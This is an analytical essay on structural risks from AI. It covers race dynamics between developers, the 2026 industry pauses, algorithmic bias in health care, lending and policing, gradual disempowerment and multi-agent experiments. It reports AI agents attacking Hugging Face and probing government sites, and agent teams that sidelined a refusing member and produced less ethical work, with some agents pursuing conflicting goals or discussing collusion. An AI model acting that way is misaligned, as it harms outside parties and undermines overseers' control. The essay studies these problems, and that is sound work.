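Different payoffs call for a different remedy. Suppose that both developers would rather be careful together than win by going fast, perhaps because a serious accident would ruin the market for everyone:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too (4 against 3). If B goes fast, A does best by going fast (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both go fast, because in either case neither would want to change course alone. Two developers who both want to be careful can still end up racing if each fears that the other will.

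Being careful is better for A if the probability p that B will be careful is more than two-thirds, because A expects 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from going fast. A credible assurance can solve the whole problem if it raises each developer's confidence in the other above that level. An inspector whom both of them trust might be able to provide it, though a press release might not be enough.

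Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote a remark about autonomous weapons that seems to describe this game. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought that the United States would build such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their machines' speed. If he was right and the adversaries felt the same way, inspections that showed each side what the other was building could keep both from building them. If one side would build the weapons regardless, the other side would only learn from inspections that it was losing.

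Knowing which game the developers are playing is therefore important, but it is hard to find out. In both games, a developer that expects its rival to go fast will go fast too. The games differ only in what a developer does when it is confident that its rival will be careful, which seldom happens. Developers also have reason to say they are in an assurance game, because it makes them sound responsible. When in doubt, a penalty is the safer remedy, because a penalty slightly above 2 would make being careful the better choice in both games, whereas assurance works in only one.

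Neither game includes the public. Competition can make products safer when buyers value safety and can judge it, as many parents do when they choose a car seat. But Elaine Herzberg was not Uber's customer, so her safety affected Uber's payoff only through the law, the company's reputation and the consciences of its staff. A monopolist could have neglected her too, so competition worsens this problem but does not create it. So "both careful" may be the best outcome for the developers and still not be careful enough for everyone else.

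### Testing the model on 2026

If AI companies were in the prisoner's dilemma above, no company would hold back on its own. Events in 2026 only partly fit that prediction.

In February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A developer would want to drop an unconditional promise to be careful if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, or if it were in an assurance game and less than two-thirds sure that its rivals would be careful too. The change therefore doesn't show which game Anthropic thought it was in. The condition about a lead makes sense in either game, because a company loses least by pausing when it is too far ahead for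 anyone to catch up.

Over the summer, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both paused some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that after its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

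OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its latest models. It would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

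These pauses count against a strict reading of the model, in which competition makes restraint impossible. No binding agreement required them, and nothing obliged competitors to stop at the same time. Either going fast was not the best choice for these companies then, or their leaders were not choosing by payoffs alone. The September decisions are the stronger evidence, because the pause had no fixed end and the company gave up a planned release.

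The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies will hold back before anything has gone wrong. All of them followed incidents or worrying tests, when carrying on had become riskier for the companies. Another incident could have lost either company customers and brought lawsuits or new laws, so the first one may have worked like the penalty in the game. Uber did much the same in 2018. It stopped all its road tests the day after Herzberg died, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing there, and did not resume for nine months. Few people would take that as proof that Uber had been careful enough beforehand. The summer pauses were also partial and lasted only weeks, so a leading company may lose little by them.

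Company leaders have since asked for coordination. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

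One would expect this from companies in an assurance game. One company makes a visible move, another matches it, and evaluators inside the companies could make each company's promises more believable to the other. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for coordination, because each would rather get 3 than 1. The test of their sincerity is whether they would accept penalties for breaking the agreement, since a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down should welcome a penalty that also applied to all its rivals.

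The agreement that followed has no such penalty. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments might be enough in an assurance game if rivals can see what the auditors find. In a prisoner's dilemma they would fail unless a company lost something after a bad audit, such as customers or insurance. The accord is also about how companies supervise themselves, and a company could follow all of it without slowing down.

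The evidence on voluntary measures from self-driving cars is mixed. The federal government invited developers to submit safety reports, but only 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB investigation, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. Pennsylvania's testing permit was also voluntary, yet all six developers that tested there applied for one. State officials thought developers valued the permit as a stamp of approval. The difference may be that Pennsylvania reviewed the applications and sent every one back for more information, whereas nobody in the federal government assessed the reports. Developers seem more likely to join a voluntary scheme if approval depends on a real review.

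### How experts rank competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

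Experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks over the next five years, assuming that companies and governments carried on as before. It ranked second, with an average score of 3.49 out of 5, but dangerous AI capabilities, which ranked first, and weapons and cyberattacks, which ranked third, had the same score to two decimal places. The experts thought that competition had a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

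When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. Five other risks stayed above 10%. This would fit the idea that a race is a problem of incentives, which a modest penalty or a credible assurance might fix. But Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting values have more room to fall, and that the experts may have been imagining quite different measures.

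The ranking warrants caution. The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so those who rated competition may have been unusually worried about it. When all the experts picked their three main concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

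A more basic problem is that competition causes harm mostly through other risks on the list. If a company rushes out a model that helps someone build a weapon, the deaths could count under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. The ranking can't show how much of the danger in those other categories would remain if developers weren't racing. A government would need to know that before deciding how much effort to put into slowing a race.

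## What harm would remain if every AI system worked as specified?

Some AI systems harm people even when they do what their designers asked. Engineers can't address this harm as they would a malfunction, such as a car failing to recognise a pedestrian, which they can try to repair. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "systemic risks", such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy, separately from malfunctions.

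If technical safety succeeded completely, every system would follow its specification, and the specification would match what its operator wants. Some harms that look structural would then shrink a great deal, as one of the best-known studies of algorithmic bias suggests.

### Predicting need instead of cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using a hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

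The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race. Its designers built it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions because they received less care, so accurate cost predictions understated their needs.

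Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same records to see what a different target would do. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year, 26.7% were. The change had a price for hospitals that mainly want to find expensive patients, since the top group now accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. (A more dramatic figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until those at the cut-off were equally ill. It measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of a new target.)

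Human judgement made much less difference. Doctors reviewed many of the scores before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random choice among patients with the same scores would have produced.

This is a strong result for technical safety. Changing one variable nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group without any reform of the health system. The result also shows that a bias with social causes does not necessarily need a social remedy.

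But the new target changes who gets a place without addressing why Black patients received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet poorer patients may still lack transport, child care or time off work. Many Black patients distrust the health system, which some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Doctors may also judge Black patients' pain differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Patients who don't get a place would still face these barriers with a better algorithm. The barriers may also distort the new target, because a chronic condition appears in the records only if someone has diagnosed it.

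Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that the usual fairness methods overlook structural barriers. Those methods compare people by race or sex and tend to leave out where they live. Adult, a dataset long used to test fairness methods, contains no addresses. Tang and colleagues want researchers to measure conditions that people in a place share, such as school funding or pollution. A postcode is only a label for these conditions, which they point out people can improve.

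A model of college admissions illustrates the problem. In the model, applicants' preparation depends on whether they live in a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants more often live in the poor one. If a college simply admitted more minority applicants, it might mostly admit those from the rich region, because they are better prepared. The model makes the strong assumption that race makes no further difference once region is known, and the evidence on doctors and trust suggests that this would be wrong in health care. Measuring where people live is therefore useful, but it should not replace measuring race.

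### An accurate lender and a growing gap

Hospitals could reduce one disparity by choosing a better prediction target. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) shows how a disparity in lending can keep growing even when a system predicts the right thing perfectly.

Suppose a lender knows exactly how likely each applicant is to pay on time. It ignores race and approves everyone whose probability, *p*, is above a single threshold. Borrowers who pay on time build up credit and wealth, so their probability of paying on time in the next round rises by an amount *k*. For borrowers who pay late, it falls by *c* times *k*, where *c* is the severity of the penalty for lateness relative to the reward for paying on time. Applicants who don't get a loan stay where they were. An approved borrower therefore gains, on average,

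*pk* − (1 − *p*)*ck* = *k*[*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)].

A loan helps a borrower on average only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the penalty is twice the reward (*c* = 2), the probability *p* must be above two-thirds.

Suppose everyone in the better-off group starts at 0.9 and everyone in the worse-off group at 0.7, with *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 2. Borrowers in the better-off group gain 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.07, and move to 0.97. Those in the worse-off group gain 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.6), or 0.01, and move to 0.71. Both groups have benefited, but the gap between them has grown from 0.20 to 0.26.

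Changing the threshold does not help:

| Approval threshold | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (approves both groups) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 (approves only the better-off) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 (approves nobody) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The only threshold that stops the gap growing is one that denies everyone a loan.

With a milder penalty, *c* = 0.5, the groups move to 0.985 and 0.755. Both end up higher than under any of the thresholds above, but the gap still grows, though only to 0.23. In one round, the gap increases by *k*(1 + *c*) times its starting size, so it would reach 0.22 even with no penalty. Removing the penalty for the worse-off group alone would only hold the gap at 0.20, because both groups would gain 0.07. The worse-off group can start to catch up only after the better-off group reaches the maximum probability of 1.

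A threshold can narrow the gap if the lender is willing to make people worse off. Suppose the groups start at 0.6 and 0.4, *c* is 2, and the threshold is 0.5. The lender approves only the better-off group, but its members are so likely to pay late that the loans make them worse off. They fall to 0.58, the others stay at 0.4, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is the basis for a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

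Zhang and Hosoi prove, for the model in general, that one threshold is best for both groups and that the group that started ahead stays ahead under it. This is because the lender then approves only people whom a loan will help, and the help increases with *p*. One of their corollaries implies that no threshold can stop the gap from growing. That is too strong, since the example with 0.6 and 0.4 is an exception. In their abstract, they claim only that, under some conditions, any threshold will perpetuate the disparity unless the lender departs from the policy that is best for both groups.

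They also prove that, if nothing outside the model intervenes, every borrower eventually either becomes certain to pay on time or falls below the threshold and never gets another loan.

They then compare three policies: changing only the threshold, reducing the penalty for everyone, and using the same resources to make a larger reduction for the disadvantaged group. The best policy depends on where the groups start and what the policymaker wants. In many of their simulations, a policymaker who cares mostly about equality should change only the threshold, because harming the better-off group narrows the gap. One who cares mostly about total benefit should more often reduce the penalty for the disadvantaged group, because that group often has the most to gain from a smaller penalty.

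Finally, they tried the model on people who applied for home loans in Massachusetts in 2021. The application records give race but not repayment, so they used 8,867 mortgages with known payment histories to estimate each applicant's risk of paying late. White applicants had lower predicted risks across the whole range. When *c* was below 1, both groups' probability of repayment approached 1 over 20 rounds under every policy. When *c* was 2, the best threshold led to an average repayment probability of about 0.94 for White applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants. If policymakers could reduce a high penalty substantially, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone.

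Only the starting positions in this exercise come from data. Zhang and Hosoi chose the values of *k* and *c* and assumed the rule that moves people up and down. The starting positions are also rough, since Zhang and Hosoi had no credit scores for the applicants, and a simpler version of their risk model explained only about 2% of the variation in late payment. They also assumed that everyone reapplies each round, and they left out the lender's profits. In practice, a lender that had to be more lenient with late payers might charge more or lend less, and either could hurt the people the policy was meant to help.

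Whatever the exact numbers, an accurate, race-blind algorithm can widen a gap if a loan helps secure borrowers more than insecure ones. Zhang and Hosoi suggest letting borrowers pause mortgage payments in a crisis and reducing how much one late payment lowers a credit score. They think the model may fit renters better than homeowners, because a missed rent payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing. A tenant like Sandy has little room for a late payment, and a more accurate screening algorithm would not give her more room.

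### Accurate records, lopsided patrols

An algorithm can also change the data it later learns from. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied how this happens.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either one would find a crime every other day. By chance, the records start with six crimes in the first neighbourhood and four in the second. Each morning, software sends the city's one spare patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime. After 100 days, the records show 56 crimes in the first neighbourhood and still four in the second. Every record is true and the software has followed its instructions, but the first neighbourhood now appears to have fourteen times as much crime as the second.

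In the less crude model that Ensign and colleagues used, police are more likely to visit an area the larger its share of recorded crime, so both areas get some patrols. Even so, a small difference in the areas' real crime rates can eventually lead police to send nearly all patrols to one of them. Including crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues also found a technical solution. If the software gives less weight to crimes that police discover in heavily patrolled areas, it can learn the true crime rates and the loop stops. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, uses the loop to argue that an action that seems acceptable by itself can change its surroundings, with effects nobody intended. That is true, but the example also shows that engineers can sometimes understand and correct for such effects. Here,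 they needed only to know where the patrols had been. It would be much harder to correct for how a hiring tool changes which degrees students choose, or how a news feed changes what people want to read.

Correct crime rates could direct police patrols to the right neighbourhood, but they would not determine what officers do there. If patrols mostly stop and search young men, sending them to that neighbourhood may still do harm.

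### Many firms, one algorithm

An algorithm can improve every decision it makes and still lead to worse results when everyone uses it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model of firms that compete to hire from the same pool of applicants.

In a small example, two firms each have one job to fill, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter would spot her half of the time, independently of the other. A hiring algorithm would spot her 70% of the time. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her, with firm A's first.

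| | B uses its recruiter | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its recruiter** | 37.5%, 37.5% | 32.5%, 52.5% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 52.5%, 32.5% | 35%, 35% |

If both firms rely on recruiters, the first to choose hires her half of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm has a separate 50% chance of hiring her, so one of them hires her 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires her 70% of the time. But when the algorithm misses her for the first firm, it also misses her for the second, so her overall chance of being hired stays at 70%.

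Each firm does better with the algorithm whether the other uses recruiters (52.5% against 37.5%) or the algorithm (35% against 32.5%). So both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The developers' race to release is the same kind of trap, but here the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters and nobody has cut corners.

The applicant loses too, and her loss grows with the number of firms. Five independent recruiters would all wrongly reject her about 3% of the time, but five firms using the same algorithm would all do so 30% of the time, because they would all repeat the same mistake.

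One possible remedy is a second algorithm that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes. If each firm used a different algorithm, at least one firm would find her 91% of the time, and each would have good reason to choose the algorithm its rival didn't use. The harm therefore depends on a lack of independent alternatives. Such a lack may be common, because a few large suppliers can sell more cheaply than many small ones, and rival suppliers may train their products on much the same data. Competition authorities and large buyers could help keep several suppliers in business, and engineers could help by measuring how often different products reject the same people.

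Kleinberg and Raghavan show what can happen, but not how often it does. In the example, an algorithm that spotted the candidate more than 75% of the time would do better than the two recruiters, even if both firms used it.

### Do good agents make a good team?

Companies increasingly give a job to a team of AI agents instead of one, and the agents might divide the work, message each other and combine the results. If developers have trained each agent to refuse unethical requests, one might expect the team to be at least as careful as its members.

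*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on twelve test tasks. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on conduct that US federal agencies had called unlawful. For each client, one proposal was written by a single agent and another by a team of agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. One client was a regional bank that wanted to expand and raise its profit margins. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory loans before agreeing to a $335 million settlement. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news when false stories attracted more views, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

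Another AI model graded the proposals for business value and how well they followed the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a 1-to-7 scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. On one task, about selling painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

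The messages between the agents suggest two reasons. Agents working on a small piece of the job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so its objection never reached the agent that wrote the final proposal. People who have worked in large organisations may recognise both problems. Simple forms of review within the team did not close the gap.

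The grading may be a weakness, since an AI judge could simply give cautious language higher scores. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. The raters found the same gap, although their scores correlated only moderately with the AI's (0.566, where the maximum is 1). The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary office work. They claim only that realistic cases exist in which good behaviour by one agent does not carry over to a team, not that every model shows the gap.

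Großmann summarises three other experiments from 2026 that point the same way:

- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it stuck to its own default opinion. Pressure to conform could push a whole population of agents towards the opposite opinion.
- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk in private. Some began to pursue conflicting goals and the group did worse, although agents that discussed colluding did not always go through with it.
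- Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted, and this could substantially change the group's decision.

As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies, including the one by Shen and colleagues, shows that the agents were perfectly aligned at the start. A single agent that scores 5.16 out of 7 on painkiller sales clearly was not. Working in teams may have magnified small faults that better training would remove. The experiments are therefore good evidence that testing agents individually is not enough, but weak evidence that flawless agents would form a harmful team.

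A natural technical response is to treat the team of agents as the system and align that. This seems right if one company runs all the agents, because the company can test the whole team before using it and make sure that an agent's refusal reaches someone with the power to stop the work. Großmann replies that the same problem returns in the larger system of other teams, customers and governments that the team deals with. Nobody designs or tests that system as a whole, so it has no obvious operator who could apply technical safety measures.

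### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the most ambitious argument about this larger system, which is that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled or tried to seize power.

On one view, economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but on this view they have worked as well as they have partly because of this dependence.

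If AI systems can do most of people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will depend less on people. A firm that keeps people in charge longer than its rivals may lose business, and a country that does so may fall behind. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their people. Change in one area also speeds up change in the others. For instance, companies that need few workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can make those laws seem normal. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they might no longer be able to.

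Many public institutions rely on participation requiring effort. Großmann, drawing on work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, notes that people could always submit hundreds of comments or legal filings, but that doing so used to take a lot of effort. If every resident's AI assistant can write a polished objection to every planned building, a planning office could receive more than it can read, even though each assistant has served its user well. Officials might then skim the objections or have an AI system summarise them, and residents would have less influence than when they wrote fewer letters by hand.

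One objection to the larger argument is that aligned AI systems would still have owners. If machines did all the work but obeyed their shareholders, some people would be extremely powerful and others would have little say. That could be terrible, but humans would still be in control, and concentrated power is an old problem. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would constrain the owners too, since those who put human interests ahead of growth would lose ground to those who didn't. The strength of this pressure would depend on whether laws and treaties could limit it.

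Another objection is that political influence depends less on being useful than this argument assumes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their votes. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' labour less, at least if they were already strong. The cases do not show what would happen if almost nobody's labour were needed, or if a government could also replace its police and soldiers.

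Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt the premise more generally, treating AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. Großmann agrees, but adds that institutions themselves respond to new capabilities and incentives, so they may pass on the pressure instead of absorbing it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a severe harm that no test of a single AI system would detect. It offers a mechanism and historical comparisons but no measurements, so it can't establish how likely that harm is.

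### Could aligned AI repair the structures?

Social structures can lead people to use AI in harmful ways, but defenders of technical safety can reply that trustworthy AI would also be an excellent tool for improving those structures.

AI that worked as specified could help people coordinate. An AI adviser that its user could trust might warn of slow-moving dangers, find compromises that negotiators had missed, or help thousands of tenants agree on common demands. People often fail to cooperate because talking to everyone takes too long, and AI could make that much faster. But advice does not change what each side stands to gain. In the race between two developers, each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so an AI adviser that faithfully served one developer's interests would tell it to go fast. The adviser could also suggest seeking a binding agreement, but someone would still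 have to enforce it.

Technical tools could help with enforcement too. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computing power they use to train AI models. Each will worry that the other is cheating. A device that let inspectors confirm how much computation a data centre had done, without exposing the models, could remove much of that worry. This might be nearly enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the countries would also need a penalty for cheating. In either case, they would first have to agree to let the inspectors in.

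Alignment can also help governments regulate AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research agenda, points out that if developers can train models towards any target they choose, governments can regulate models using "fuzzy specifications". A law might require, for example, that a financial assistant not exploit a customer's distress. No programmer could write that as a precise rule, so the law would be hard to apply without reliable alignment methods. This seems the best of these replies because it shows that a structural intervention may depend on technical progress.

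A more radical reply is to extend alignment to institutions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) accept that an AI system could follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. In their main example, social media, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Some of what the user cared about is lost at each step. They describe a similar problem in schools, where political pressure focuses debate on test scores and nobody gets to argue for producing creative citizens. Regulation could correct such mistakes, but it may take years while the technology changes in months.

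One proposal is to align AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". A list of preferences records only that someone chose to keep scrolling. A thick model would also represent why people value something and how it relates to their other values, so a system could distinguish scrolling out of friendship from scrolling out of compulsion. The proposed uses include personal assistants, negotiation, markets and democratic regulation.

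Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few working examples. A more basic problem is that a better description of friendship gives a platform no reason to change if its income depends on the hours users spend scrolling, even if it already knows they regret those hours. Someone would have to change how the company makes money, for instance through a tax, a new rule or a different kind of ownership. Full-stack alignment is therefore a useful account of what reformed institutions should pay attention to, but technical safety can only complement the structural intervention needed to reform them.

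### What was alignment supposed to do?

Many safety researchers would say that none of this counts against their work, because they never set out to prevent every harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, covers only harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole, and leaves out structural risks because they "often require new norms or institutions", which an AI developer cannot easily create. It also describes technical work as "only half of the picture" and calls for shared standards so that competition does not weaken safety.

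That is a sensible division of labour. A brake manufacturer isn't responsible for traffic jams, and an AI safety team would probably do a bad job of reforming the housing market. Many researchers define their aims this way without mistakenly thinking that alignment is enough.

Großmann objects that the narrower aim of concentrating on catastrophes assumes people can tell in advance which risks might become catastrophic, even though small changes in a complex society can build on each other until they cross a threshold. This is a fair warning against ignoring slow or indirect harms. But almost any change might grow into a disaster in a way nobody foresees, so the warning can't guide a research budget by itself, and a safety team has to start with the dangers it can describe.

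In *AI Safety*, an opinion piece, Deepak P. (2024) worries that the word "safe" could make harmful products look respectable, such as an app that sets gig workers' pay as low as it can to raise the platform's profits. Such an app might pass every test for bugs, hacking and misuse. Deepak P. offers little evidence that the word has had this effect, apart from changes in how European officials used "safety" while drafting the EU's AI Act. Still, the confusion seems likely enough to guard against, and doing so would take little effort. A safety certificate could list which harms the assessors looked for and which they did not.

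## What harm would remain if everyone acted rightly?

When machines that work as specified still do harm, the people around them may need to behave better. Philosophers distinguish *full compliance*, in which everyone acts as a moral theory requires, from *partial compliance*, in which only some people do. Harm that persists under full compliance is a harder problem for ethics than harm that comes from partial compliance, because there is no bad behaviour left to correct.

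*Act-utilitarianism* is a good theory to test. It holds that an act is right if no other act open to the person would have better consequences overall. This requires people to do as much good as they can, so if any theory of individual conduct could prevent every avoidable harm, we would expect this one to.

### When only some people do right

Act-utilitarianism demands far more than ordinary decency. The landlords and developers in Sandy's story did what law and custom allow, but they could have done more good by charging less or building cheaper flats. If they had all been act-utilitarians, she would probably have a home.

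The theory also solves the developers' prisoner's dilemma. Their payoffs add up to 6 if both are careful, 4 if only one is, and 2 if neither is. A developer that wanted the largest total would be careful whatever its rival did, so two such developers would both be careful without a regulator.

This holds for every prisoner's dilemma, as the legal philosopher Donald Regan (1980) proves in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Suppose that each person has an option that does the most good whatever the others do, but that some other pattern of choices would be better than everyone taking that option. If people switch from the other pattern to their best options one at a time, no switch can make things worse, so the final result must be at least as good as the pattern they started from. This contradicts the supposition, so a prisoner's dilemma can arise only if people have different aims.

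Some moral theories do give people different aims. Suppose parents ought to put their own children first, and each of two parents can give either a benefit of 1 to her own child or a benefit of 2 to the other's. If both do as they ought, each child gets 1, when each would have got 2 if the parents had helped each other's children. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people in this position should consider what they can achieve together.

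Under act utilitarianism, though, the harm in a prisoner's dilemma comes entirely from partial compliance. If only one developer cares about the total, it will be careful, its rival will go fast, and the total will be 4 instead of 6. Defenders of ethics can fairly blame the rival for the lost 2, but they still need some way to deal with rivals who don't care about ethics.

### Two people and two buttons

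Even when everyone acts rightly, people with the same aim can end up with a worse outcome than they could have had. In an example that philosophers credit to Allan Gibbard and Regan, Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The table shows how good each outcome is for the world as a whole.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
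| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the outcome would have been 0 instead of 6, so he was right not to push. The same is true of Poof. Both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than it could have been.

They would also have complied if they had both pushed. Regan calls act-utilitarianism "indeterminate" because full compliance with it is consistent with outcomes of different value. He proves that a group can achieve the best possible outcome only if everyone in it complies, but full compliance does not guarantee that outcome.

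A city could face the same problem. Suppose a housing association could build cheap flats on an empty site, and a bus company could run a service there, but each would be useless without the other. If neither acts, each can correctly say that acting alone would have wasted money, even if both want only to help people like Sandy.

A large group can also do less good than it could, even when each person acts rightly given what the others do. In an example from Regan's book, 100 people can each do 1 unit of good alone, or join a project that does 110 units if at least 60 take part. If nobody else is joining, each person is right to work alone, because joining would give up 1 unit for nothing. The total is then 100, whereas it would be 150 if 60 joined and the other 40 worked alone. Regan thinks that saving resources in a shortage and paying taxes often have much the same structure.

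J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism by arguing that rational people of goodwill who understood each other would choose the best combination, so Whiff and Poof would both push. Regan agrees that they should, but points out that common sense, not act-utilitarianism, supports this answer. If Poof does not push for some reason, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either.

In practice, Whiff has to guess what Poof will do. If he thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing 6(1 − *p*), so he should push if *p* is more than 37.5%. Two people of perfect goodwill could therefore both hold back because each thinks the other probably will.

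Talking would often solve the problem, but not always. Suppose Whiff and Poof have faced the buttons once before and neither pushed. They now agree to push next time. The agreement gives each some reason to expect the other to push, but their past behavior gives each some reason to expect the opposite. Regan says nobody can tell in general which reason will be stronger. A bad pattern can therefore survive among people who would all prefer a better one, simply because they are used to it.

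Regan makes a similar point about an insurrection that needs 500 people. An instigator who called on everyone to rise up would sacrifice himself for nothing if no one followed. Everyone might be right to stay at home, even if they would all be willing to join if enough others did.

### Regan's solution

Regan wanted a theory that would work whether everyone followed it, only some people did, or just one person did. He calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who follow it always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

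He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it judges people only by which acts they do. The button example shows why, assuming the theory always leaves people some way to comply. If Poof doesn't push, the theory can't allow Whiff to push, because Whiff would then comply but produce 0 when he could have produced 6. So Whiff must not push. By the same reasoning, Poof must not push if Whiff doesn't. But if neither pushes, both comply and they get 6 instead of 10.

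Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, therefore also covers how people make up their minds. Each person should:

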